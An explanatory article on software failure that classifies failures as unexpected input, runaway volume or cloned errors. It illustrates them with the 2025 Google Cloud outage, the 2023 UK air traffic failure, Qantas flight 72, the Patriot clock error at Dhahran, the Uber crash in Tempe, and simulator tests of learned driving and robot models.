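# How software-controlled systems fail: unexpected input, runaway volume and errors copied across machines

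## What does it mean for software to fail, and what are the three kinds of failure?

Software fails when a running system does not do what its users need. Software now places trades on stock exchanges, flies aircraft, drives some taxis and guides some weapons, so a failure can cause anything from a frozen web page to a death. Three things make these failures worse than an ordinary mistake. The system can encounter a situation its makers did not foresee, it can act so fast and so often that harm mounts before anyone stops it, and every copy of it can have the same defect.

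### Faults and failures

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the code, data or design, from a failure, which is what the running system does wrong as a result. A fault can stay harmless for years until some condition activates it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, adds a step between the two called an error, which is a wrong state inside the machine that may not show on the outside. The paper calls a fault dormant until it produces an error and active once it does. Many errors never become failures, for instance because the program overwrites a bad value before using it.

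Some writers use these words differently. In *The landscape of software failure cause models*, Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016) surveyed 156 papers and noted that "error" in the glossary of the IEEE, a large engineering society, corresponds to "fault" in the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues. Two reviewers separately sorted the papers by whether they described faults, activating conditions, errors or failures, and at first their labels differed on 73 of them.

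Faults in software also behave differently from faults in a machine part. A bearing fails because it has turned too many times, and code has nothing that corresponds to this. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) treats a program as a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs:

A_n = F(E_n, E_{n−1}, …, E_1)

Here E_1 to E_n are the inputs the program has received so far, A_n is its output at step n, and F is the program. F does not wear out, so the same program in the same state with the same input makes the same mistake on its first day of service and its thousandth. Timing counts as part of the input, which is why some faults seem to come and go. Engineers still use probability to describe software failures because, as *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) explains, most programs have so many possible inputs and paths that failures can look like a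 random process.

The formula includes every earlier input, which explains some failures that look like ageing. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes the failure of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. Its computer counted tenths of a second since startup and multiplied the count by a stored value of 0.1 that was slightly off. After 8 hours the error came to 20% of the range gate, the window in which the radar expected to find its target. After more than 100 hours the clock was about 0.34 seconds out, the battery failed to engage an incoming Scud missile, and 28 American soldiers died. No part of the program had worn out, and a restart would have set the count back to zero.

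A program changes over its life because people edit it. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration analysed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those (79%), the defect came from a change made after the product's first release. The figures are old and cover one industry, but they are a good reason not to treat long service as proof that a program is sound.

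### Code that meets its specification and still does harm

*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) defines failure more narrowly, as behaviour that departs from the specification, the document setting out what the program should do. On that definition, a program that matches its specification cannot fail. Avižienis and colleagues, however, allow that the specification itself may not adequately describe what the system is for.

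One such case came to light in 2018, when the British government disclosed that many women aged 68 to 71 had not been sent invitations to a final breast cancer screening since 2009. An estimate at the time was that between 135 and 270 of them may have had their lives shortened. According to Bernardi and colleagues, the final report traced the problem to a mismatch between how the national service specifications expressed age and how the IT system defined it. The Sleipner A oil platform, which sank off Norway in 1991 at a cost of around $700 million, is a similar case. Its designers used a standard program to calculate stresses in the concrete. The program did the calculation they had set up, but they had divided the structure into pieces too coarse for the purpose, so the results understated the shear forces in one critical wall by 45%.

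Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines failure even more broadly in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), as a loss of effective control in which the system no longer behaves as its human operator intends. Wider definitions are harder to apply, because a tester can check a program against a written document but not against an unwritten intention, and people may disagree after an accident about what they had wanted. The wider sense still seems right for machines that can injure people, since a pedestrian hit by a car is hurt whether or not the car's code matched its specification.

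### Three questions about one event

An *unexpected input* is data or a situation that the designers did not foresee or did not provide for. *Runaway volume* means automated actions that multiply or repeat faster than people or safeguards can stop them, as in the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. A *cloned error* is one defect present in every copy of a program, so all copies fail under the same condition. The first explains what set a failure off, the second how it grew, and the third why many machines shared it.

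The three kinds of failure answer different questions, so a single event can involve more than one of them. One slow machine that receives an unexpected input shows only the first kind. A thousand copies of a fast program that all receive the same unexpected input show all three, and the harm is far greater than any one kind would cause alone.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents computing, storage and software services to other companies. Requests from outside pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and has not exceeded its quota. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control and reads policies from its own regional database, but Google copies changes in those databases around the world almost immediately. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full Google's incident report, which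 describes the sequence of events.

On 29 May Google added a feature to Service Control for extra quota checks. Engineers released it region by region to catch problems early. No problems appeared because the faulty part of the new code ran only after a certain policy change, and nobody made such a change during the release, so the faulty code did not run for two weeks.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change went into the database with some fields unintentionally blank. Every region had the record within seconds. When Service Control read it, the new code followed a reference to data that did not exist (a "null pointer") and crashed because it had no instructions for handling that case. Service Control restarted, read the same record and crashed again.

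Google's engineers began work within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. They had built an off switch for this part of the code, and they finished activating it everywhere about 40 minutes after the incident began. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, the restarting servers all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it. Service Control lacked the usual precaution, randomised exponential backoff, which makes each server wait a random and growing interval before it tries again. Engineers had to slow the restarts by hand and send traffic elsewhere, and full recovery in that region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

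The blank fields were the unexpected input. The fault in Service Control was a cloned error because the copies in all regions had it. The rush of restarts was a modest case of runaway volume, since it only prolonged the outage in the larger regions and did not cause it. The fast copying of the record mattered as much as any of these. If the blank fields had reached only one region, the copies in the others would have kept working despite having the same fault.

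A preliminary summary from Google, preserved in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), says the outage lasted 3 hours overall and about 2 hours in regions other than us-central1. But the last affected product, a service for running AI models, did not fully recover until 18:18, about seven and a half hours after the trouble began. The outage hit dozens of products, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Meet. Customers also had trouble finding out what was wrong. Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes started because its status page was down too. Some customers also ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud. Ventrata, an affected business, reported problems with web checkout orders and payments.

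Nearly all of this rests on Google's own account. Google states that a feature flag, which turns on new code for a few projects at a time, would have exposed the fault before release, but this is open to doubt. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), an outsider's commentary, asks why a flag would have led anyone to try the one policy change that triggered the crash. It also suggests, as an admitted guess, that the missing backoff would have been hard to catch in testing, because the system rarely runs in conditions that call for it.

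A common-cause failure occurs when several units fail together for one shared reason. A cloned error is one kind, and a later Google outage shows another. Google Cloud (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026, customers of at least seven versions of the Gemini AI model received overload errors for 1 hour 58 minutes. All the models relied on one safety-filtering service, and a configuration change had left it unable to handle certain requests. The defect was in this shared service, so the models need not have had any defect in common.

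### Damage potential

Scharre offers two measures of how bad a failure can get. *Damage potential* is the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. It depends on how hazardous the task and its surroundings are, how fast the system acts and how long correction takes. *Aggregate damage potential* covers all copies of a system operating at the same time. Scharre devised the measures to compare weapons, but they apply just as well to a thermostat or a car.

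He gives no formula, but the simplest reading is that total harm equals the harm per action multiplied by the actions per second and the seconds until correction. For example, a hypothetical trading program begins to send faulty orders that lose $50 each. It sends ten a second, and its owner runs 200 copies.

| What stops the program | Time to correction | Damage potential of one copy | Aggregate, 200 copies |
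|---|---|---|---|
| A person notices and shuts it down | 180 seconds | $90,000 | $18 million |
| An automatic limit halts it | 2 seconds | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| A person checks each order after it goes out, before the next | One order | $50 | $10,000 |

The fault is the same in every row, but the time taken to correct it changes the loss by a factor of 1,800. The last row assumes that the person checking knows enough to recognise a bad order. Scharre makes the same assumption for systems that wait for human approval, and notes that approval given only as a formality would not count.

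A self-driving car, by contrast, takes few actions that could kill, but one is enough, so being able to correct it quickly helps less. Scharre points out that a steering wheel gives only "the illusion of control" to a distracted passenger travelling at highway speed in dense traffic.

The aggregate figure applies only if every copy meets the triggering condition and nobody stops any of them sooner. If the bad input reaches only 10 of the 200 trading programs, the loss in the first row is $900,000. But simple multiplication can also give too low a figure, because it ignores the effects that copies have on one another. In the Google outage, each restarting server added to the load on the database that the others were waiting for.

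### Other ways of sorting failures

Most published schemes start from the cause. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether people or nature produced them and whether anyone intended harm. Multiplying the options gives 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. In the survey by Feinbube and colleagues, a large share of the papers dealt only with defects in source code, and few modelled the conditions that activate a fault. Those conditions matter in the Google case, because the defect was an ordinary omission, which doesn't explain why it had no effect for two weeks and then caused crashes everywhere at once.

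Roboticists have their own schemes, some of which sort failures by component, such as sensor, power supply or gripper. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, link each failure's cause to the condition under which it appears and to its effect: the mission ends early, the robot departs from its plan, or its condition worsens without visible change. They drew on reports from about 450 dives by Sentry, an underwater research robot. Two language models did most of the sorting and agreed on 264 of 387 classifications; the researchers settled the rest by hand. The categories include cases where a robot runs its code exactly as written but still gets a poor result. They are better suited than the three-part scheme to helping a robot decide what to do next, but each describes a single robot on a single mission, so they are little help in judging how many machines will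 fail together.

The three-part scheme leaves out many causes of failure. Mechanical and electrical faults were the most common cause in the Sentry reports, and more than nine in ten of the medical device recalls that the FDA counted had causes other than software. The scheme covers worn parts, operators' mistakes and poor management only when they produce an unexpected input or a shared defect. It also leaves out deliberate misuse. An attacker can send a program data that its designers never foresaw, and the program will fail just as it would if the data had arrived by accident. But attackers search for such inputs and can send them to every copy, so past rates of accidental failure are a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed.

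## How can one unexpected input bring down a program that works as written?

Attackers search for inputs that a program cannot handle, but such inputs also occur in ordinary use. Programmers write instructions for the cases they expect. When an unexpected input arrives, a hand-written program still follows whichever instructions the input triggers, even if they make no sense for that case. Systems that learn from examples have a related problem, though nobody writes out their cases one by one.

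### The ways an input can fall outside the plan

| What is wrong with the input | Example |
|---|---|
| It is out of range | The factorial of 30 (30 × 29 × … × 1) has 33 digits, but a short program in the language OCaml returns an 18-digit number |
| It is malformed or incomplete | Blank fields in a policy record crashed Google's Service Control |
| It is valid, but in a combination nobody foresaw | A flight plan passes two places that share a code |
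| It comes at the wrong moment | Two false sensor readings arrive 1.2 seconds apart |
| It results from running longer than planned | A small clock error builds up for 100 hours |

The factorial example comes from Bernardi and colleagues, who show that nearly identical code in another language, Haskell, gives the right answer. An out-of-range number also led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

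A simple check can catch a blank field or an oversized number because the defect is visible in the input itself. Bad timing and unforeseen combinations are harder to catch because they may show up only when the program compares an input with other data or with earlier inputs.

Some inputs make a program produce a wrong result without crashing, so users don't get the warning a crash would give. For example, spreadsheet programs can alter gene names. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found such errors in 30.9% of the articles it identified with supplementary gene lists in Excel.

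### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

NATS (En Route) plc, or NERL, is the UK's main provider of air traffic control. Its FPRSA-R program receives flight plans from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, and picks out the part of each route in UK airspace so that controllers can see it. The program shut down on a public holiday in August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, appointed an independent panel to find out why. The panel's findings are in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

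At 8:32 that morning the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan met international rules. Eurocontrol had added extra waypoints, which are named points along a route, as it normally does. The program therefore had a long list of waypoints from Eurocontrol and the shorter list in the original plan. It then worked through these steps:

1. It searched for the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and found one called APSOV.
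2. It searched for the exit point and found SITET. Eurocontrol had added SITET, so it was not in the original plan, and the program correctly discarded it.
3. It tried the next candidate, ETRAT, and discarded it for the same reason.
4. It tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, so the program accepted it. But in the original plan DVL stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain.
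5. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The program treated this as corrupt data, disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode.

A backup system took over, ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

Duplicate codes were a known problem, and more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another waypoint. The shutdown also required several other conditions. The two waypoints with the same code had to lie outside the UK on either side of it, with the later one close to the exit point. The original plan had to include the earlier waypoint but omit the true exit point, and the later waypoint had to appear only in Eurocontrol's additions. NERL said the program had processed over 15 million plans before this combination occurred.

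Controllers still had about four hours of stored flight data. Staff began entering flight plans by hand, but managed only about 60 an hour, while the program handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. NERL and Eurocontrol limited traffic from 11:00, and by 13:00 they were allowing only 30 flights an hour into UK airspace.

The plan stayed in a queue in a separate message-handling system, which would remove it only after FPRSA-R had finished processing it. Each time engineers reconnected the two systems, the plan went through again and caused another shutdown. According to the CAA panel, both systems were working as designed. NERL did not contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure began. Frequentis engineers estimated that they then found the solution, moving the plan to a different queue, within 30 minutes.

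Automatic processing resumed at 14:27 and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. Of the estimated 700,000 passengers affected, 300,000 had flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by over three hours and 300,000 had shorter delays, according to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure.

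### Qantas flight 72

Angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers of an Airbus A330 can push the nose down when the reading is too high. A false reading can therefore make the aircraft dive needlessly, as happened on 7 October 2008 to a Qantas flight from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), reconstructs how the false readings passed a filter meant to stop them.

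The A330 has three units that supply the angle of attack, and the flight computers compared their values 25 times a second. Designers often use the middle of three values, because one bad unit then has little influence. Airbus did not do so here because two of the three sensors sit close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both can give wrong readings that agree with each other. The computers used the average of units 1 and 2 instead, with these safeguards:

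- If a unit differed from the middle value by more than a set amount for over 1 second, the computers ignored it for the rest of the flight.
- As soon as unit 1 or 2 differed by too much, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- After the 1.2 seconds they accepted one new reading from each of units 1 and 2, without checking whether the two agreed or limiting how far their average had jumped.
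- At other times they limited how fast the value could change.

These rules handled a sensor that stuck at a wrong value, drifted, or gave a single false spike, as well as most patterns of repeated spikes.

On flight 72, unit 1 began sending spikes marked as valid data. The ATSB concluded that it was probably attaching the number for one quantity to the label for another, but could not establish what had set this off. For two minutes the spikes did not affect the flight path. Then one spike triggered the 1.2-second hold but ended in less than a second, too soon for the computers to reject the unit. Another spike was present when the hold ended. The computers averaged its value of 50.6° with the 2.3° reported by unit 2:

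(50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 26°

Two protective functions responded to the false value of 26°. One moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4° and the other moved them by 6°. Together they pushed the nose down sharply. The aircraft descended 690 feet before returning to its altitude, and a milder dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious. At least 60 passengers had been seated with their seat belts unfastened.

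Averaging reduced an implausible reading of 50.6° to a figure below 30°. A figure above 30° would have done less harm, because the computers would have switched to a mode that lacks the protection responsible for 4° of the movement.

The timing made the input dangerous. The same unit on the same aircraft had produced similar spikes in September 2006, with false stall warnings for 30 minutes, but nobody reported any effect on the flight path. The ATSB knew of no other dive caused by spikes from one unit in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

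### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

The Patriot battery that missed a Scud at Dhahran in 1991 got its bad value from its own clock as it ran, not from unusual incoming data. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, gives the size of the error.

The error came from the stored value of 0.1 that converted the clock's count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer had only 24 bits for the number, so it stored 0.099999905, according to a worked example from Florida State University. That is too small by about one part in a million, or more exactly one part in 2^20. A hundred hours contain 360,000 seconds, so the error was:

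360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The system tracked a missile only inside the range gate, and a Scud travels so fast that a small timing error moves the gate a long way.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift at 1,676 metres per second | Shift according to GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 6 m | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 46 m | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 115 m | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 575 m | 687 m |

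The two columns of distances differ because GAO's figures imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, although its own text gives 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second. Officials said the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. GAO calculated that this would take about 20 hours, and at the slower speed it would take about 24. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, so the slower speed changes little.

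The clock error would have had almost no effect if the program had converted all its clock readings the same way. To predict a missile's path, the program subtracts the time of one radar pulse from the time of another. If both times contain the same error, the subtraction removes nearly all of it. Over one second, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than 2 millimetres. But according to *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992), about half a dozen places in the program needed a more accurate time conversion, and programmers had added it to only some of them. The program could therefore subtract a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full 0.34 seconds in the result.

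On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing the shift after 8 hours. It released corrected software on 16 February and told users on 21 February that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was. A restart would have cleared the error in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck.

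A correct clock might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. But because of the fault, the battery never engaged the missile.

### What can a program do with an input it cannot interpret?

A program can reject an unexpected input, clamp it (limit it to a permitted range or rate of change), use the last good value, stop, or hand control to a person. Each choice depends on an assumption, and most of those assumptions proved wrong at some point in these three cases.

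Rejecting inputs protects a program only if it rejects the bad ones. The Patriot's range gate was meant to screen out irrelevant objects, but once it had shifted far enough, it excluded the real missile. Airbus encountered the same problem during an A340 test flight in December 1991, when two sensors on one side were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one on the other side. Airbus added the 1.2-second hold in response.

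The last good value becomes less reliable the longer a program uses it. Airbus required a new reading after 1.2 seconds, which it considered the longest that an aircraft could safely rely on a remembered angle while manoeuvring. This was a sensible precaution against old data, but it could let in new false data. NERL had the same problem over a longer period. Its stored flight data lasted four hours, but the aircraft kept changing speed, height and route. NERL estimated that after about two hours staff could no longer keep up with the changes by hand, however much data the system had stored.

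On the Qantas flight, clamping the angle's rate of change made a false value last longer. The limit did not apply to the first reading after the hold, so the angle jumped to 26°. Once the spike ended, the limit applied and slowed the return to the true figure. In Airbus's simulation of the first dive, the false 26° lasted about 0.4 seconds, but the protective functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds. The ATSB still listed limits on each sensor's input among the features that could have prevented or reduced the problem. A clamp can therefore help or harm, depending on where in the calculation it is applied.

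NERL argued that the program was right to stop because it could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, and stopping would set off an alarm and bring an engineer. Frequentis added that skipping a message could corrupt later ones, since airlines send amendments that depend on the original plan. Both arguments have some merit, because wrong data on a controller's screen could be far more dangerous than a delay. But the CAA panel concluded that the system should have been able to set aside data that would make it stop.

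Later evidence supports the panel. In June 2024 NERL tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have sent the plan to staff for manual processing and carried on with the rest. That version included a check for nonsensical results that NERL had not known about. Frequentis largely rewrote the software in 2021, and the new version lacked the check.

Shutting down is also an option only when the task can wait. The air traffic program could shut down because staff could reduce the number of flights. An airliner's flight computers cannot all shut down in flight, because someone or something has to keep controlling the aircraft.

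A handover to a person fails if that person lacks the time, the capacity or the information to take over. On flight 72 the captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but the stick had no effect for about two seconds because the computers were still responding to the false angle. He also faced repeated false warnings that he could not silence. NERL lacked capacity. The company estimated that manual entry could match 80% of the program's output only with about 200 more staff, costing £10.75 million a year, and would cause more errors. The panel accepted that expanding manual entry in this way was not worthwhile.

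The engineers on site at NERL each covered 50 to 60 systems and were not expected to know any of them in detail. An on-call specialist first tried to fix the problem remotely, then needed an hour and a half to reach the site. A more senior engineer did not recognise the fault message. The alarm was supposed to make stopping safe, but the engineers could learn from it only that the system had failed, not how to remove the faulty plan from the queue.

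### Are these failures only missing checks?

After any such failure, someone can describe a check that would have prevented it. Pointing to that check is informative only if the developers could have worked it out beforehand from what the program was supposed to do. The three cases differ in whether they could have.

The air traffic failure fits the claim best. NERL's design document required the program to handle duplicate waypoints. Frequentis acknowledged that its programmers had missed the necessary logic because the coding was more complex than they had expected. NERL and Frequentis argued that nobody could reasonably have found this particular case before the system went into use. But the CAA panel expected the two companies to have tested a function that the specification required. A test of the duplicate-waypoint requirement might well have exposed the fault without anyone imagining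 this exact flight.

Even here, the specification was a limited guide. NERL did not know that the 2018 software contained the useful test, so it had no reason to check that the test had survived the rewrite. The repeated sending of the same plan was not a coding mistake either, because nobody had provided a way to remove a message that kept failing.

The Patriot had both kinds of defect. Leaving the accurate time conversion out of some places was a coding mistake that a careful review could have found. The other defect was that the requirement no longer matched how soldiers were using the system. The designers had expected soldiers to use it against aircraft and cruise missiles much slower than a Scud, and to run it for only a few hours at one location so that it would avoid detection. A test based on those expectations could have passed, because the target was still inside the gate after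 8 hours. Army officials had the Israeli data but assumed that no one would run a battery long enough for the error to matter, and they did not calculate how long a battery could run before it stopped working.

Other defence systems have had the same problem as the Patriot. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* describes poorly defined and changing requirements, along with flawed testing, as recurring problems in US defence software.

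Qantas 72 is the strongest evidence against the claim. Airbus required the aircraft to behave acceptably if one of the three angle-of-attack values kept rising or falling, and the program met that requirement. No requirement mentioned repeated spikes, so a programmer could have checked every line against the specification and found nothing wrong. The maker of the sensor unit had not identified this kind of failure in its safety analysis, and Airbus assumed the filter could handle any problem with a single unit.

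The ATSB thought a broader requirement, that the filter withstand any failure of a single unit, would not necessarily have led to more analysis or testing, because Airbus believed the filter already did so. A requirement about repeated spikes would probably have worked, but realistically nobody would have written one without already knowing of the problem. Investigators put more weight on how engineers had examined the design. They thought a systematic study of how the filter handled every type of input would probably have revealed the problem, especially if it had covered the moment when the hold ended and normal operation resumed. Such a study would be difficult for a whole flight control system, but easier to justify for a small part that engineers had just changed, as Airbus had changed the filter after the 1991 test flight.

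## Why do learned systems fail on situations they have not seen?

People wrote the rules for Airbus's filter, so engineers could have studied how it handled each type of input. Nobody writes such rules for a learned system. Developers start with a general mathematical function that has millions or billions of adjustable numbers. They feed it examples, such as labelled photographs or recordings of human driving, and adjust the numbers until its outputs match the examples closely enough. The finished system then produces an output for any new input, even if it resembles none of the examples.

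### No list of valid inputs

The British air traffic program stopped when a flight plan broke one of its rules. A learned system has no rule to break unless engineers add one separately. Suppose a program that labels images has three labels: vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle. It computes a score for each label, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

p_i = e^(s_i) ÷ (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + e^(s_3))

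Here s_i is the score for label i. Scores of 8, 3 and 1 give 99.2%, 0.7% and 0.1%. A photograph of a sofa lying in the road also produces three scores, and one can still be far higher than the others. The percentages only compare the labels with each other and don't measure whether any of them fits the object, so the program can give a wrong label a high percentage without any error message.

Robots that follow written instructions can also fail without any sign of error. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements of a robot arm. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, deleted the instruction and found that one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they changed the instruction, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and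 the robots tended to carry out the original task.

An *out-of-distribution input* is an input unlike the examples engineers used to train the system. The boundary is not sharp, and people are bad at judging where it is. In the same experiments, new wall and table textures did fairly little harm to several models, but moving the target object to a new place harmed them a lot.

### The long tail of rare events

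A few everyday situations account for most of the miles driven, and a very large number of rare ones, known as the long tail, make up the rest. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, a driverless taxi company, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for these rare scenes. Automatic filters selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total, which is roughly one mile in 3,000. The scenes included a flock of birds and a falling scooter. The percentage depends on what Waymo chose to count as rare, and a rare scene is not necessarily a hard one.

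Events that are each very rare can be routine in total. Suppose there are 5,000 types of odd event and each happens once in 10 million miles on average. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet any particular type about once in 830 years. But some event from the list would turn up every 2,000 miles:

5,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000,000) = 1 ÷ 2,000

A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day would meet 50 of them daily.

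More training data reduces surprises, but with diminishing returns. If events happen independently, the chance that a type with rate r per mile never appears in M miles of data is e^(−rM). The table includes another 50,000 types that each happen only once in a billion miles.

| Miles of training data | Types never seen, of the 5,000 | Types never seen, of the 50,000 | Fleet's daily encounters with unseen types |
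|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 50,000 | 55 |
| 20 million | 677 | 49,010 | 12 |
| 40 million | 92 | 48,039 | 6 |
| 80 million | 2 | 46,156 | 5 |

In this invented example, increasing the data from 20 to 40 million miles halves the surprises. Doubling it again removes only about a fifth of the rest, because nearly all of them now come from the rarer group. An unseen type need not cause a failure, though. A car that has never seen a sofa might still avoid one because its training included mattresses.

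### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a system that Uber was still developing. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It gave each object a class and then predicted its path from the class and its earlier positions. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' report, identifies several rules that mattered that night:

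- When an object's class changed, the system ignored its earlier positions.
- It treated an object of unknown class, labelled "other", as stationary.
- It did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict a crossing from their movement, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

It never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
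|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
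| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and avoiding a collision required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard when that would only soften an impact. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

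The braking delay probably mattered less than the four seconds of wrong predictions before it. Uber limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could increase. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had started braking immediately, within those limits, the impact would still have been at around 30 to 35 mph.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It followed a real object for 5.6 seconds but classified it wrongly and used the classification badly. The Tempe crash is a mixed case because the NTSB describes machine learning as part of how companies develop such systems, but people chose the rules that discarded the object's history and delayed braking.

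Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them to expect it. The input was unexpected only in that the software made no proper provision for it.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

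The investigators also found that Uber had made a lapse like hers more likely and more dangerous. In autumn 2017 the company cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the video. It also had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The investigators listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there among the contributing factors. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, adds that Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests, and that staff could not halt testing over a safety concern.

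Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and revised the software to keep each object's history when its classification changed and to account for people crossing anywhere. In the company's own simulation, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

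### Tests with unusual scenes

To measure how often unfamiliar scenes make learned systems fail, researchers change a scene in a controlled way and compare the results. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in a simulator on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one included one of 17 new types of scene, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a road completely blocked by hay bales.

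The success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, so a model that had completed 80% of the ordinary routes would complete about 62% of the changed ones. Some of the changed routes had a wall across the road, usually printed with a full-size picture of a road. On these, the four best models all went from nearly perfect scores to zero. One of them failed to react even though it had lidar, which can detect a wall whatever is printed on it.

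Better perception would not have prevented every failure. The simulator gave a model called PlanT 2.0 the exact position of every object, but the model's combined score still fell by 69.5% on the fully blocked roads. A hand-written driving program with the same information lost less than 2% of its success rate across the benchmark. The comparison favors the hand-written program because the researchers had extended it to cover the new scenes, but its result shows that most of the routes were drivable.

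Fei and colleagues ran a similar test on ten robot-arm models, also in simulation, and changed seven aspects of the scene. The table gives the share of tasks that three of the models completed.

| Model | Original scene | Camera changed | Arm starts in another pose | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% |

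Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is debatable for the camera because some of its new positions came from a cone of up to 75 degrees. They also tested OpenVLA-OFT with changes combined. If two changes act independently, and one leaves 90% of a robot's successes while the other leaves 60%, both together should leave 54%. The results were consistently worse than such calculations predict. Tests that vary one thing at a time can therefore make a robot look more reliable than it would be when several things differ at once.

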